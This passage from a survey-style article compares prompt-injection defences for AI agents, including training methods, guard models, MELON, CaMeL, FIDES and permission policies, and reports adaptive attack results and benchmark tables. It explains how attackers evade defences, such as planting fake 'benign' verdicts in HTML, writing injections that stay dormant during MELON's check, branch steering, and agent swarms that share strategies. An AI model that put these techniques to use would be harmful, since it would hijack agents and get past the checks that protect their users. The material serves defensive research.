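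Their method, RAISED, starts with a frozen copy of the model, which invents 10,000 tool-use tasks, solves them and writes injections for them. Many of the tasks can be completed only by following guidance from a tool. A second copy then learns to match the frozen copy's behaviour, which is called self-distillation:

$$L = \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(q_i\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid h_i')\big)$$

Here qᵢ is the frozen model's list of probabilities for the next token at position i, given a clean history. The term p_θ(· | hᵢ′) is the corresponding list from the model being trained, given a history hᵢ′ that sometimes contains an injection. The target is qᵢ whether or not hᵢ′ contains one.

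SecPO and RAISED both use the undefended model's behaviour on clean input as the target. SecPO compares one right and one wrong reply, while RAISED matches the probabilities at every token. RAISED's approach is similar to the divergence term in TRADES, which keeps an image classifier's output on an attacked image close to its output on the clean one. TRADES uses the current model for both outputs, whereas RAISED uses a fixed copy for the clean one.

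The table gives results for Gemma-4-12B, another small open model.

| Defence | AgentDojo utility (%) | AgentDojo ASR (%) | AgentDyn utility (%) | AgentDyn ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 39.5 | 61.7 | 53.4 |
| SecAlign++ | 77.3 | 1.1 | 45.6 | 1.0 |
| RAISED | 83.5 | 1.0 | 60.0 | 1.6 |

RAISED was about as robust as SecAlign++ and kept much more utility. The two defences were trained on different data, and the SecAlign++ data contained no tool use. But when Dhouib and colleagues compared several methods using the same training data, self-distillation still preserved more utility than DPO at similar robustness.

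The effect of preference training on utility seems to depend heavily on the model. In tests by Chen and colleagues, Meta-SecAlign raised the utility of Qwen3.6-27B on AgentDyn from 71.7% to 76.7%. In tests by He and colleagues, it reduced the utility of Llama-3.1-8B on AgentDojo from 40.2% to 29.9%.

The low success rates against RAISED come from static attacks, so they are weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who adapts. Chen and colleagues tested a model trained with SecOPD, another distillation method. Static attacks hijacked it in 3.0% of AgentDojo cases, but the genetic attack succeeded in 86.7% of SEP cases. Replacing SecOPD's training attacks with those from the SecPO search reduced the genetic attack's success rate to 34.4%. So although self-distillation helps preserve utility, it also needs strong training attacks.

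### Lessons from image classifiers

Training on a predictable attack is risky for agents as well as image classifiers. An image classifier trained against a single-step attack can learn to resist that attack and still fail under smaller changes to the image. PISmith repeated its attack strategies during training, which seems to have caused a milder version of this problem in agents.

The usual way to find training attacks, following the gradient for a few steps as in PGD training, did not work well on text. Chen and colleagues inserted ten vectors among the numbers that represent the words, then adjusted them over five or ten gradient steps to make the model obey the injection. Fixed templates hijacked models trained this way in 2.2% to 7.0% of SEP cases, compared with 1.8% for models trained on static text. In one version, a general knowledge score also fell from 45.2% to 25.9% when the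 number of steps rose from five to ten. As with latent adversarial training, the model may have learned to resist attacks that no real text could produce.

Adversarial training for images also generates new attacks against the current model at every update. This seems less necessary for text, at least with the SecPO loss. Training on attacks saved from Llama-3.1-8B protected Qwen3.6-27B about as well as it protected Llama itself, with both search attacks succeeding 12% to 13% of the time.

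Robustness to one kind of injection also generalized to other kinds better than robustness to one kind of image change usually does. The SecPO version of Qwen3.6-27B was trained only on text, but it resisted instructions written into pictures. An adaptive attack with up to 1,600 attempts never succeeded against it in three tests, but succeeded in 77% to 100% of cases against the undefended model and Meta-SecAlign.

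Clean accuracy also fell much less. PGD training lowers a CIFAR-10 classifier's clean accuracy by about ten percentage points, while SecPO and RAISED caused almost no loss on most benchmarks. This is probably because pixel changes alter the same values that encode the image, so a classifier has to give up some useful detail to resist them. An injection is usually extra text in a part of the input that the software has labelled as untrusted, so the agent can ignore the injection and still use the rest of the input.

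Text has no perturbation budget, but GPT-Red's validity checks partly serve the same purpose as the projection in PGD by limiting the attack to what an outsider could do. Within those limits, the attacker can still write almost anything, and a result like SecPO's 8.8% holds only for one search method and 800 attempts.

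## Can the system around the model prevent harm when an injection succeeds?

Software outside the model can stop many harmful actions even when the model follows an injected instruction. Detectors stop the agent when they find signs of an attack, so they may miss an unfamiliar one. Designers of containment systems assume that some injections will succeed, and limit what the model can do when that happens. These limits can guarantee that certain actions never happen, but current designs also stop agents from finishing many legitimate tasks. Neither approach reliably keeps false information out of the agent's answers.

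### Guard models

A guard model is a separate model that checks the agent's input for injections before the agent reads it. PromptGuard, a small classifier from Meta, is a widely used example. He et al. tested it with Qwen3-4B on AgentDojo, using an attack that imitates the markers between messages in the model's input. PromptGuard cut the attack success rate from 46.19% to 0.24%, but the agent completed the user's task in 16.19% of cases, compared with 31.90% without a defence.

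The agent failed so many tasks because PromptGuard discards any email or document it flags, including the data the agent needs, as Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* explains. An attacker who can edit a shared document could therefore stop the agent from reading it by adding an obvious injection. PromptGuard also missed most injections that named the agent's tools. These succeeded 31.19% of the time with PromptGuard and 41.90% without it.

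Newer guards detect far more injections. In *WARD*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a guard for web-browsing agents on about 177,000 examples. It reads the user's request, the page's HTML and a screenshot, because some injections appear only in the HTML or only in the screenshot. The smaller WARD model, with 0.8 billion parameters, caught 99.6% of injections on websites and platforms absent from its training, and every injection in four other benchmarks. The second version of PromptGuard caught 9.4% on the same websites, though it reads only text and was not designed for this task.

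WARD also raises few false alarms. During 802 ordinary web tasks, it wrongly flagged about 20 of roughly 7,600 steps (0.26%), and the agent completed about three fewer tasks as a result. A competing guard flagged 13% of steps. WARD runs alongside the agent and usually finishes before it does, so it adds no noticeable delay.

A guard is also a language model, so an attacker can try to inject instructions into it. When Cao and colleagues added fake "benign" verdicts to the HTML of malicious pages, the competing guard's detection rate fell from 85.2% to 22.9%. WARD caught all such pages, but only after training on similar attacks. On one benchmark, a version without that training caught 38.1%.

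The last stage of WARD's training uses an attacker model that rewrites its injections after seeing the guard's reasoning. When the same kind of attacker had ten attempts per case on new websites, it got past the two WARD models in about 3% and 6% of cases. This is a good result, but the attacker used the method WARD had trained against, and it had only ten attempts, compared with 800 in the SecPO tests.

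### Comparing the agent's actions with and without the user's task

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, look for injections in the agent's behaviour instead of in the text. If an injection has taken over the agent, its next action depends on the injected text and hardly at all on the user's request. The agent should therefore take much the same action if the request is replaced by something else. MELON checks this before each action:

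1. Run the model a second time on the same tool results, with a neutral request in place of the user's. The neutral request is to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it.
2. Store every tool call that the model makes in this second run.
3. Convert the agent's real next call and the stored calls into lists of numbers that represent their meaning.
4. Stop the agent if the real call closely matches any stored one.

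Suppose a user asks for a summary of the week's meetings, and one calendar entry contains a hidden instruction to email the user's passwords to a stranger. Both runs produce the same call to send that email, so MELON stops the agent. Without the hidden instruction, the second run would produce a summary and no tool calls. MELON stores calls from earlier steps because an agent may finish the user's task before obeying the injection.

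With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, MELON cut the success rate of the strongest of four static attacks from 51.03% to 0.95%, but it also reduced benign utility from 80.41% to 68.04%. Nine of the 97 ordinary tasks set off false alarms. In all nine, the user had asked the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as an online to-do list. Zhu and colleagues argue that these cases are real security risks. That is fair, but blocking tasks the user asked for makes the agent less useful.

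In 73% of 66 attacks that MELON missed across three models, the attacker tried to influence what the agent told the user, for example to recommend an expensive purchase. MELON compares only tool calls, so it cannot catch these attacks. In another 15%, the agent reused information it already had but made a new call to fetch it in the second run, so the calls did not match.

The paper's title calls the defence provable because combining n different neutral requests gives a bound on the share of missed attacks:

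$$P(\text{miss}) \le \exp\big(-2n(\mu-\theta)^2\big)$$

Here μ is the average similarity between the real and repeated actions during an attack, and θ is the threshold for an alarm. With 100 neutral requests, μ at 0.7 and θ at 0.5, the bound is e⁻⁸, or about 0.03%. The proof requires the 100 results to be independent, but they all come from the same model reading the same injection. An attacker can also look for an injection with a lower μ, such as one that takes effect only if the user has asked for a particular task. The bound is therefore much weaker than a certificate for an image classifier.

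### CaMeL: an email task step by step

Google DeepMind researchers introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on developer Simon Willison's suggestion to use one model for planning and another for reading untrusted text. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL combines this separation with labels that record where each piece of data came from.

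Suppose a user asks an agent to find the caterer's address in Maria's latest email and send the caterer the guest list. CaMeL would handle the task roughly like this:

1. The planning model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, but no emails. It writes a short program.

```
message = get_latest_email(sender="Maria")
address = ask_reader("Find the caterer's address", message, EmailAddress)
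guests = read_file("guest_list.txt")
send_email(address, guests)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line and stores the email. The planning model never sees it.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the address. The interpreter accepts only an answer in the format of an email address.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with the people who may read it. The address came from an email, which an outsider could have influenced, and the guest list is private.
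5. Before the last line runs, a policy checks the tool, the values and their labels. A policy is a short function that allows or refuses the action. Here it might refuse to send a private file to an address from an untrusted source. TechSpot notes that the interpreter can also ask the user to confirm.

Suppose Maria forwarded a message that contains a hidden instruction to send the whole inbox to a stranger. The reading model might obey, but it has no tools, and the program has no line that forwards the inbox. The injection can at most change the address, which would send the guest list to the attacker. Separating the two models would not prevent this, so the labels and the policy are meant to catch it.

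### What CaMeL guarantees

As long as the interpreter works correctly, text in an email cannot add a new kind of action to the plan, and every action must pass the policy. An attacker therefore gains nothing by searching for more persuasive wording, which no detector or training method guarantees.

The guarantee does not cover the content that the reading model produces. If the user asks for a summary of recent emails, one email could contain an instruction to leave the summary empty or to report a false deadline. The agent would then send an empty or false summary to the right person, and a policy that only restricts recipients would not block it. A stricter policy could block everything from untrusted sources, but then the agent could not summarise emails.

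If the policy leaves the final decision to the user by asking them to confirm the caterer's address, the user has to notice that the address is wrong. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, warn that frequent requests lead to confirmation fatigue, where people approve whatever appears.

Software errors can also undermine the guarantee, just as they can produce false certificates for image classifiers. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports holes in CaMeL's defences and proposes a formally verified interpreter instead. CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that features of that language make strong guarantees about information flow difficult.

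CaMeL checks each action only when the program reaches it. If a company requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network, CaMeL may do hours of analysis before it finds that the plan has no approval step. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore check the whole program before it runs. Their software converts the program into a diagram of all its possible paths and looks for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it sends that path to the planning model as feedback, and the model tries again. The diagram allows loops to repeat any number of times, so the check sometimes rejects a safe plan.

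The table shows results from He and colleagues for Qwen3-4B on AgentDojo. ASR and utility under attack are averages over five static attacks. PIGuard is another guard model that reads text.

| Defence | ASR (%) | Utility under attack (%) | Benign utility (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.29 | 44.48 | 61.86 |
| PromptGuard | 10.29 | 25.52 | 63.92 |
| PIGuard | 3.33 | 33.76 | 63.92 |
| MELON | 3.86 | 37.67 | 54.64 |
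| CaMeL | 1.71 | 37.05 | 57.73 |

CaMeL had the lowest attack success rate of the five and reduced benign utility by about four points, though on Llama-3.1-8B it did not reduce it. A model trained with PIPETTE did better on all three measures but lacks CaMeL's guarantee.

Some of CaMeL's drawbacks come from planning without seeing any data. The planning model has to write code that handles a tool's output before the tool has produced any, so it needs an exact description of the output's format. AgentDojo's tool descriptions don't include this, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that researchers had to add it to get reasonable utility. Adding it is a one-time job for each set of tools.

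### FIDES: labels without a fixed plan

FIDES, the Microsoft system that Costa and colleagues built, also labels data, but its model chooses one step at a time like an ordinary agent. Each value is labeled trusted or untrusted and has a list of permitted readers. When the agent combines values, the result keeps the restrictions on all of them. Anything based partly on untrusted data is therefore untrusted. If Ana, Ben and Cem may read one document, and Ben, Cem and Dora another, only Ben and Cem may read a text based on both.

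If a system only attaches these labels to an ordinary agent's conversation, everything the agent decides after reading one untrusted email is untrusted, and the policy blocks all later payments and other consequential actions. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted values from the model. The model receives a name such as "email 1, body" in place of the text, and can pass the value to a tool without reading it. To summarise an email, it calls an isolated model without tools, which stores the summary under another name.

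The table gives benign utility on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The last column is the plain average of the four settings.

| Agent | Workspace (%) | Travel (%) | Banking (%) | Slack (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Ordinary, with labels and policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

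Hiding untrusted values recovered eight points on average, but FIDES still completed far fewer tasks than the unprotected agent. Part of the loss came from GPT-4o, which often confused the names of hidden values. With OpenAI's reasoning model o1, utility in the travel setting rose from 41% to 68%, and the average lead over the ordinary agent with policy checks doubled to 16 points. Better models should reduce the loss further, though some banking tasks fail because the policy forbids what the user asked for.

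A static attack succeeded 152 times against the unprotected agent and never against FIDES with policy checks. AgentDojo's automatic scoring had counted three successes against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues excluded cases in which the policy had blocked or permitted the action, or the attack had only changed some text. The count of zero therefore means that no attack broke a policy, but an action the policy permitted could still have done harm.

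They also had an easier labelling job than a real developer would, because they marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. Outside a benchmark, a developer has to work out in advance where an attacker could write, and a single wrong label can let an injection through.

FIDES does not stop indirect leaks either. Suppose an agent opens one public website if a medical file contains a certain diagnosis, and another if it doesn't. The agent never sends the file anywhere, but anyone who sees which site it visited can tell whether the file contains that diagnosis. Blocking such leaks completely would prevent an agent from using almost any public tool after reading private data, so Costa and colleagues accept the risk.

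### Permission policies

A permission policy limits which tools an agent may use and what values it may pass to them, without tracking where the values came from. A user might allow payments of up to $100 to saved contacts and nothing else. Progent lets people write such rules for each tool. Rules are easier to add to an existing agent than labels, but they can't distinguish a contact the user named from one named in an injected email.

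The simplest permission policy on AgentDojo is a tool filter, in which the model picks the tools it needs before it reads any outside content and the software disables the rest. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, the filter cut the strongest attack's success rate on GPT-4o from 51.03% to 6.52%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed without an attack also fell, from 80.41% to 65.98%. On o3-mini and Llama-3.3-70B, it disabled so many tools that the agents completed only 4.12% of ordinary tasks. The filter also doesn't stop attacks that need only the tools the task requires, such as an injection that tells the agent to send an email when the user's task also involves sending one.

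*Bounded Agents* (2026) tests a permission layer under the assumption that the attacker already controls the model and can make it issue any tool call. This is a sensible worst case because the result does not depend on how well the model resists injection. The test covers only attacker goals that involve a tool call, which leaves 609 of AgentDojo's 949 pairs of user tasks and attacker goals.

### Tasks whose next step depends on untrusted data

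In many requests, part of the plan depends on what the agent reads along the way. A user might ask an agent to book a museum if the forecast is rain, pick the cheapest of several flights, or follow the setup instructions in a file. Wang and colleagues call these context-dependent tasks and judge that 34 of the 41 defences they surveyed cannot handle them. By Costa and colleagues' count, such tasks make up 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks and 10% of its travel tasks, but over 40% in the banking and Slack settings.

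FIDES includes a partial solution. Suppose the user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The isolated model reads the emails and may answer only yes or no. The planning model uses that answer to decide whether to create an event. If it creates one, the isolated model fills in the date and participants, which the planning model does not receive. A yes or no answer cannot contain an injected instruction, so a policy can reasonably let it influence the next action. The AgentDojo results above do not include this feature.

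But a single yes or no can still do harm. If the user has told the agent to cancel a trip when the hotel is closed, a false notice on the hotel's page is enough to make the agent cancel it. The attacker adds no new action to the plan, but chooses which of the planned actions the agent takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which applies the same separation to agents that operate a computer, calls this "branch steering" and tests redundant checks as a defense.

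Labels that record where data came from can't separate legitimate data from an attack when both come from the same source. In AgentDojo's bill-paying task, the real account number and a planted one would both be in the same untrusted file. A policy that blocks untrusted account numbers prevents the theft but also leaves the bill unpaid. Someone has to decide whether to trust the file, and software that tracks only its origin can't make that decision.

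Wang and colleagues built the AgentPI benchmark to measure these cases and tested eight defences on GPT-4o-mini. Progent and MELON stopped nearly all attacks that made the agent use the wrong tool or that abused a user's permission to follow a file's instructions. Neither helped much when the attack changed a value, invented a fact that decided the next step, or corrupted a comparison such as finding the lowest price. In those cases the agent's tool call looks normal, and only the reason for it is wrong.

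### Trust, utility and delay

None of the eight defences combined high trustworthiness, high utility and low delay. Wang and colleagues define trustworthiness as both security and the ability to explain why the defence allowed or blocked an action. Simple changes to the prompt, such as marking the boundaries of untrusted text, kept the agent fast and useful but gave little protection. Task Shield, which has a language model check whether each action serves the user's request, took 3.1 times as long as an undefended agent. MELON took 1.9 times as long, although Zhu and colleagues had expected little delay because its two runs can happen in parallel.

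Tasks took 79% as long with Progent as with no defence, but only because it stopped many of them early. Its utility fell below 30%, yet it would have looked excellent in a test that reported only speed and ASR.

This trade-off probably isn't a general law. The study used one fairly weak model and did not run CaMeL or FIDES. WARD adds almost no delay and causes few tasks to fail, and SecPO's training hardly changes utility, although neither gives a guarantee. Utility loss seems hardest to avoid when a defence has to block an action completely, because it then also blocks the action when the user wants it.

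### Claude Opus 5 in the browser

Companies can combine several imperfect defences. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports a test of its strongest set of safeguards, called auto mode, on an agent that uses a web browser. Probes scan what the agent reads for injections, and a separate classifier blocks dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both. The test used attacks by professional testers, with ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios that Anthropic never used in training. The table shows results for models with extended reasoning turned on.

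| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards (%) | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70 | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93 | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7 | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5 | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |

The results for Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 are the best evidence that the safeguards work, because attacks succeeded in most scenarios without them and in almost none with them. Opus 5 resisted most attacks by itself, so auto mode had fewer attacks to stop. Earlier safeguards were much weaker. In a different browser test, Anthropic found that its original safeguards lowered the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while an improved version lowered it to 1.4%.

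Zero failures in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2% for similar scenarios. Repeated attempts also help attackers. In a coding test that allowed 200 attempts per scenario, they succeeded in 4 of 40 scenarios against Opus 5 with probes alone. Anthropic ran the browser test itself and measured only attacks, so the results don't show how often auto mode blocks actions the user wanted.

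## How robust are the best agents, and how should robustness be measured?

The best language agents now resist over 99% of single injection attempts in some tests, but persistent attackers still succeed in many scenarios. Results depend so heavily on the attacker's skill and number of attempts that a success rate is of little use unless both are reported. Researchers first learned this from image classifiers, where defences that looked strong in their developers' tests repeatedly failed when others tested them.

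### Image defences that hid their gradients

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partly, within the budgets set by the original papers. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training, and the PGD version kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

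If a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 32 before it classifies an image, a tiny change to a value usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Athalye and colleagues ran steps like this as usual to get the model's output, but computed the gradient as if the step had left the image unchanged. This works because the processed image looks much like the original. For defences that alter each image at random, they averaged the gradient over many random alterations.

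They also list three signs that a test is faulty: a multi-step attack does worse than a single-step one, an attacker with full access does worse than one who can only send queries, or an attacker who can change the image without limit succeeds less than 100% of the time. That last attacker can replace the whole image, so any failure means the attack isn't working properly.

By 2020, nearly all developers tested their defences with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still broke all thirteen defences they examined. Developers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers and used only known techniques, but no single technique worked on all thirteen. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks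 cannot be fully automated. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still names only adversarial training and certified defences, such as randomised smoothing, as image defences that withstand adaptive attacks.

AutoAttack, introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), automates as much of the test as possible. It combines four attacks with fixed settings, so developers can't weaken the test by choosing poor settings. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls. Another, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so a defense can't stop it by hiding them.

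One of the PGD versions also replaces the cross-entropy loss, because scaling up a classifier's scores can make that loss's gradient vanish without changing any label. Suppose the top score is 20 points above the others. Multiplying all the scores by ten increases the lead to 200, and the probability of each other label falls to around 10⁻⁸⁷. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, so the gradient vanishes. The new loss divides one difference between scores by another, so the factor of ten cancels out.

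AutoAttack was tested on over 50 models from 35 papers, and in all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported. For 13 models, the accuracy was more than ten points lower. RobustBench, which Bunzel calls the most widely used benchmark for robustness, relies on AutoAttack. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack only as a minimum test, and the MeanSparse models lost more accuracy under attacks adapted to them than under AutoAttack.

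### Twelve language-model defences

Research on language models repeated the pattern. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. For most of the injection defences, they used a genetic search like the one in the SecPO tests, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the attacker and up to 800 attempts per case. For most of the other defences, they trained an attacker model with reinforcement learning.

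The table compares AgentDojo's static template with the adaptive attacks. The first seven rows use Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent. A dash means the defence was not in the static comparison.

| Defence | How it works | Static ASR (%) | Adaptive ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 28 | 99 |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | 21 | 95 |
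| PromptGuard | Detects injections | 26 | 94 |
| Protect AI | Detects injections | 15 | 90 |
| Model Armor | Detects injections | 28 | 90 |
| MELON | Compares actions with and without the user's task | 0 | 89 |
| PIGuard | Detects injections | 0 | 71 |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model on injections | 5 | 96 |
| StruQ | Trains the model on injections | – | 100 |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a secret task | – | 100 |
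| Circuit breakers | Disrupts harmful answers inside the model | – | 100 |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | – | 98 |

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero. The attacks needed few attempts, with a median of between 13 and 46 before the first success on Gemini, depending on the defence. Attackers also did better when they knew the defence. MELON repeats each step with a request to summarise the content, and an attacker who knew this could write injections that stayed inactive during a summary. This raised the success rate on Llama-3.3-70B from 76% to 95%.

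The results for GPT-5 Mini show how badly a static test can mislead. The static template never succeeded against it even with no defence, so any defence would have looked perfect. The genetic search hijacked the model in 75% of cases with no defence, 75% with PromptGuard, 81% with Protect AI and 49% with PIGuard. But PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

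More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes, and together they did better than the search. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that the search also attacked, while the search succeeded in 69%. That comparison favours people, because hundreds of them tried independently and the search ran only once. Of the three people who attempted every scenario, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

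Nasr and colleagues did not test CaMeL or the tool filter, which fix the agent's plan or tools before it reads anything untrusted. Most of their attacks could not have worked against such systems. Their results are strong evidence against detectors, defensive prompts and training on static attacks, but don't apply to defences that restrict what the agent can do.

### What repeated attempts reveal

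A success rate for single attempts doesn't show how much an attacker gains by trying again. Claude Opus 4.5 was among the most robust models of 2025. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the model's results on a Gray Swan benchmark of strong injections. The table compares these results with two simple calculations.

| Attempts | Measured ASR (%) | Equal chance in every scenario (%) | 63% of scenarios vulnerable (%) |
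|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 33.6 | 38 | 34 |
| 100 | 63 | 99 | 63 |

The third column shows the success rates we would expect if every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success. These are roughly right for ten attempts but far too high for 100, which suggests that some scenarios are harder to attack than others. The last column shows the rates we would expect if each attempt had a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of scenarios and no chance in the rest, and it fits almost exactly. Other mixtures could also fit, and the remaining 37% may be very hard to attack rather than immune.

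The relevant success rate depends on the attacker. If an attacker plants text on a popular web page, the single-attempt rate is enough to estimate how many agents will be hijacked. At 4.7%, 10,000 visits by similar agents would lead to about 470 hijackings. The rate over many attempts is a better guide when an attacker wants one company's files and will keep trying.

Anthropic found the same unevenness when it tested coding agents with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan. With no safeguards, 0.56% of Shade's attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 with extended thinking. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, 200 attempts per scenario would have broken about 27 of the 40, but Shade broke 13. The share of successful attempts and the number of broken scenarios can also move in opposite directions. For Claude Mythos 5, adding probes lowered the share from 0.45% to 0.41%, while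 the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11.

Results from different years are hard to compare because the attackers change too. In Anthropic's 2025 test of agents that operate a computer, the Shade attacker never succeeded against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking. In a later test, it succeeded in 7 of 14 scenarios against the newer Opus 4.8. The attacker had probably improved, since Anthropic had said it would develop stronger attacks, though the newer model could also be weaker.

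### Current models on a shared benchmark

Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark allows some comparison between companies. It builds on the public competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, with 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks chosen because they worked on several models. The results in the table come from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, except the figure for Fable 5, which comes from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

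| Model | ASR, one attempt (%) | ASR within 15 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 2.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 5.9 |
| Muse Spark | – | 16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 20.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | 30.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 43.9 |

Anthropic has since called Claude Mythos 5.1 its most robust model on this benchmark. The test does not obviously favour Anthropic, since the Claude models had no extra safeguards and the other models may have had some. But the attacks are static, and an attacker who worked directly on one of these models would probably do better. Participants did attack Gemini 3.1 Pro during the competition, so Anthropic treats its result for that model as not comparable.

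### Why GPT-5.6 looks better in OpenAI's tests

OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are much lower than 20%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded in about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. The direct attacks involve users trying to override higher-priority instructions, so the 0.05% is not evidence about planted text. The 3.77% is an average over single attempts, close to the 3.1% for one attempt in Anthropic's comparison. Most of the apparent conflict therefore arises because the 20% figure allows 15 attempts instead of one.

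The number of attempts doesn't fully explain the differences between OpenAI's and Anthropic's results. In OpenAI's indirect tests, Luna failed least often (2.94%), followed by Terra (3.32%) and Sol. In Anthropic's comparison the order is reversed, and Luna fails more than twice as often as Sol. The kind of attack probably matters too, since OpenAI's tests use injections from GPT-Red and Anthropic's comparison uses injections written by people.

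GPT-5.6 Sol also did barely better than GPT-5.5 on the IPI benchmark. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had already helped train previous models, but the small gain still suggests that the latest round of training protected the model mainly against attacks like GPT-Red's.

### A swarm of attacking agents

Researchers at Google DeepMind doubt that good scores on such benchmarks mean the problem is nearly solved. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) note that attacks from Gray Swan's competition succeed against recent Gemini models less than 1% of the time. They then built a harder test with 100 scenarios, in which the attacker tries to get the agent to make a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's request. In one scenario, a user books a tutoring session, and the attacker plants text in the booking tool's reply to make the agent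 record a set of vital signs.

The goal is deliberately harmless. A model might refuse to send out passwords because this is obviously dangerous, even if it usually obeys planted text. When the goal is harmless, the model can resist only by recognising that the instruction didn't come from the user.

The attacker is 16 AI agents in eight teams. Each agent can test up to 20 injections per scenario, or 320 in total. The agents share notes and their best attempts. A program gives an attempt 0.4 points if the target model calls the tool the attacker wanted and up to 0.6 more if the details are right, so the agents can tell when a failed attempt came close. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each model resisted every attempt.

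| Target model | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking, 150 attempts (%) | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 attempts (%) | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 87 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73 | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70 | 31 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Gemini 4 Argon looked perfectly robust against the weaker attacker. An attacker as capable as the target succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 within 320. Successful attacks grew faster than attempts, so there is no sign that they were levelling off by 320 attempts. Kurakin and colleagues found that the stronger attacker was better at making the unwanted tool call look like a necessary step in the user's task.

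An attacker that learns across scenarios can do even better. In the main tests, the attacking agents started with a fixed list of strategies that had worked on an older Gemini model. When Gemini 4 Argon, as the attacker, instead started with an empty list and added each new successful strategy, the share of scenarios that Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted fell from 34% to 5%. Showing the attacker the target's reasoning also helped, lowering Gemini 4 Argon's own resistance to the weaker attacker from 100% to 92%.

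These results overstate the danger to an ordinary user. Kurakin and colleagues turned off Google's defences outside the model, and many real attacks have harmful goals that a model may refuse. In a smaller test on AgentDojo with those defences on, a swarm that used GLM-5.3 hijacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts. That attacker was weaker and had far fewer attempts, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to the defences.

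### Counting the attacker's computation

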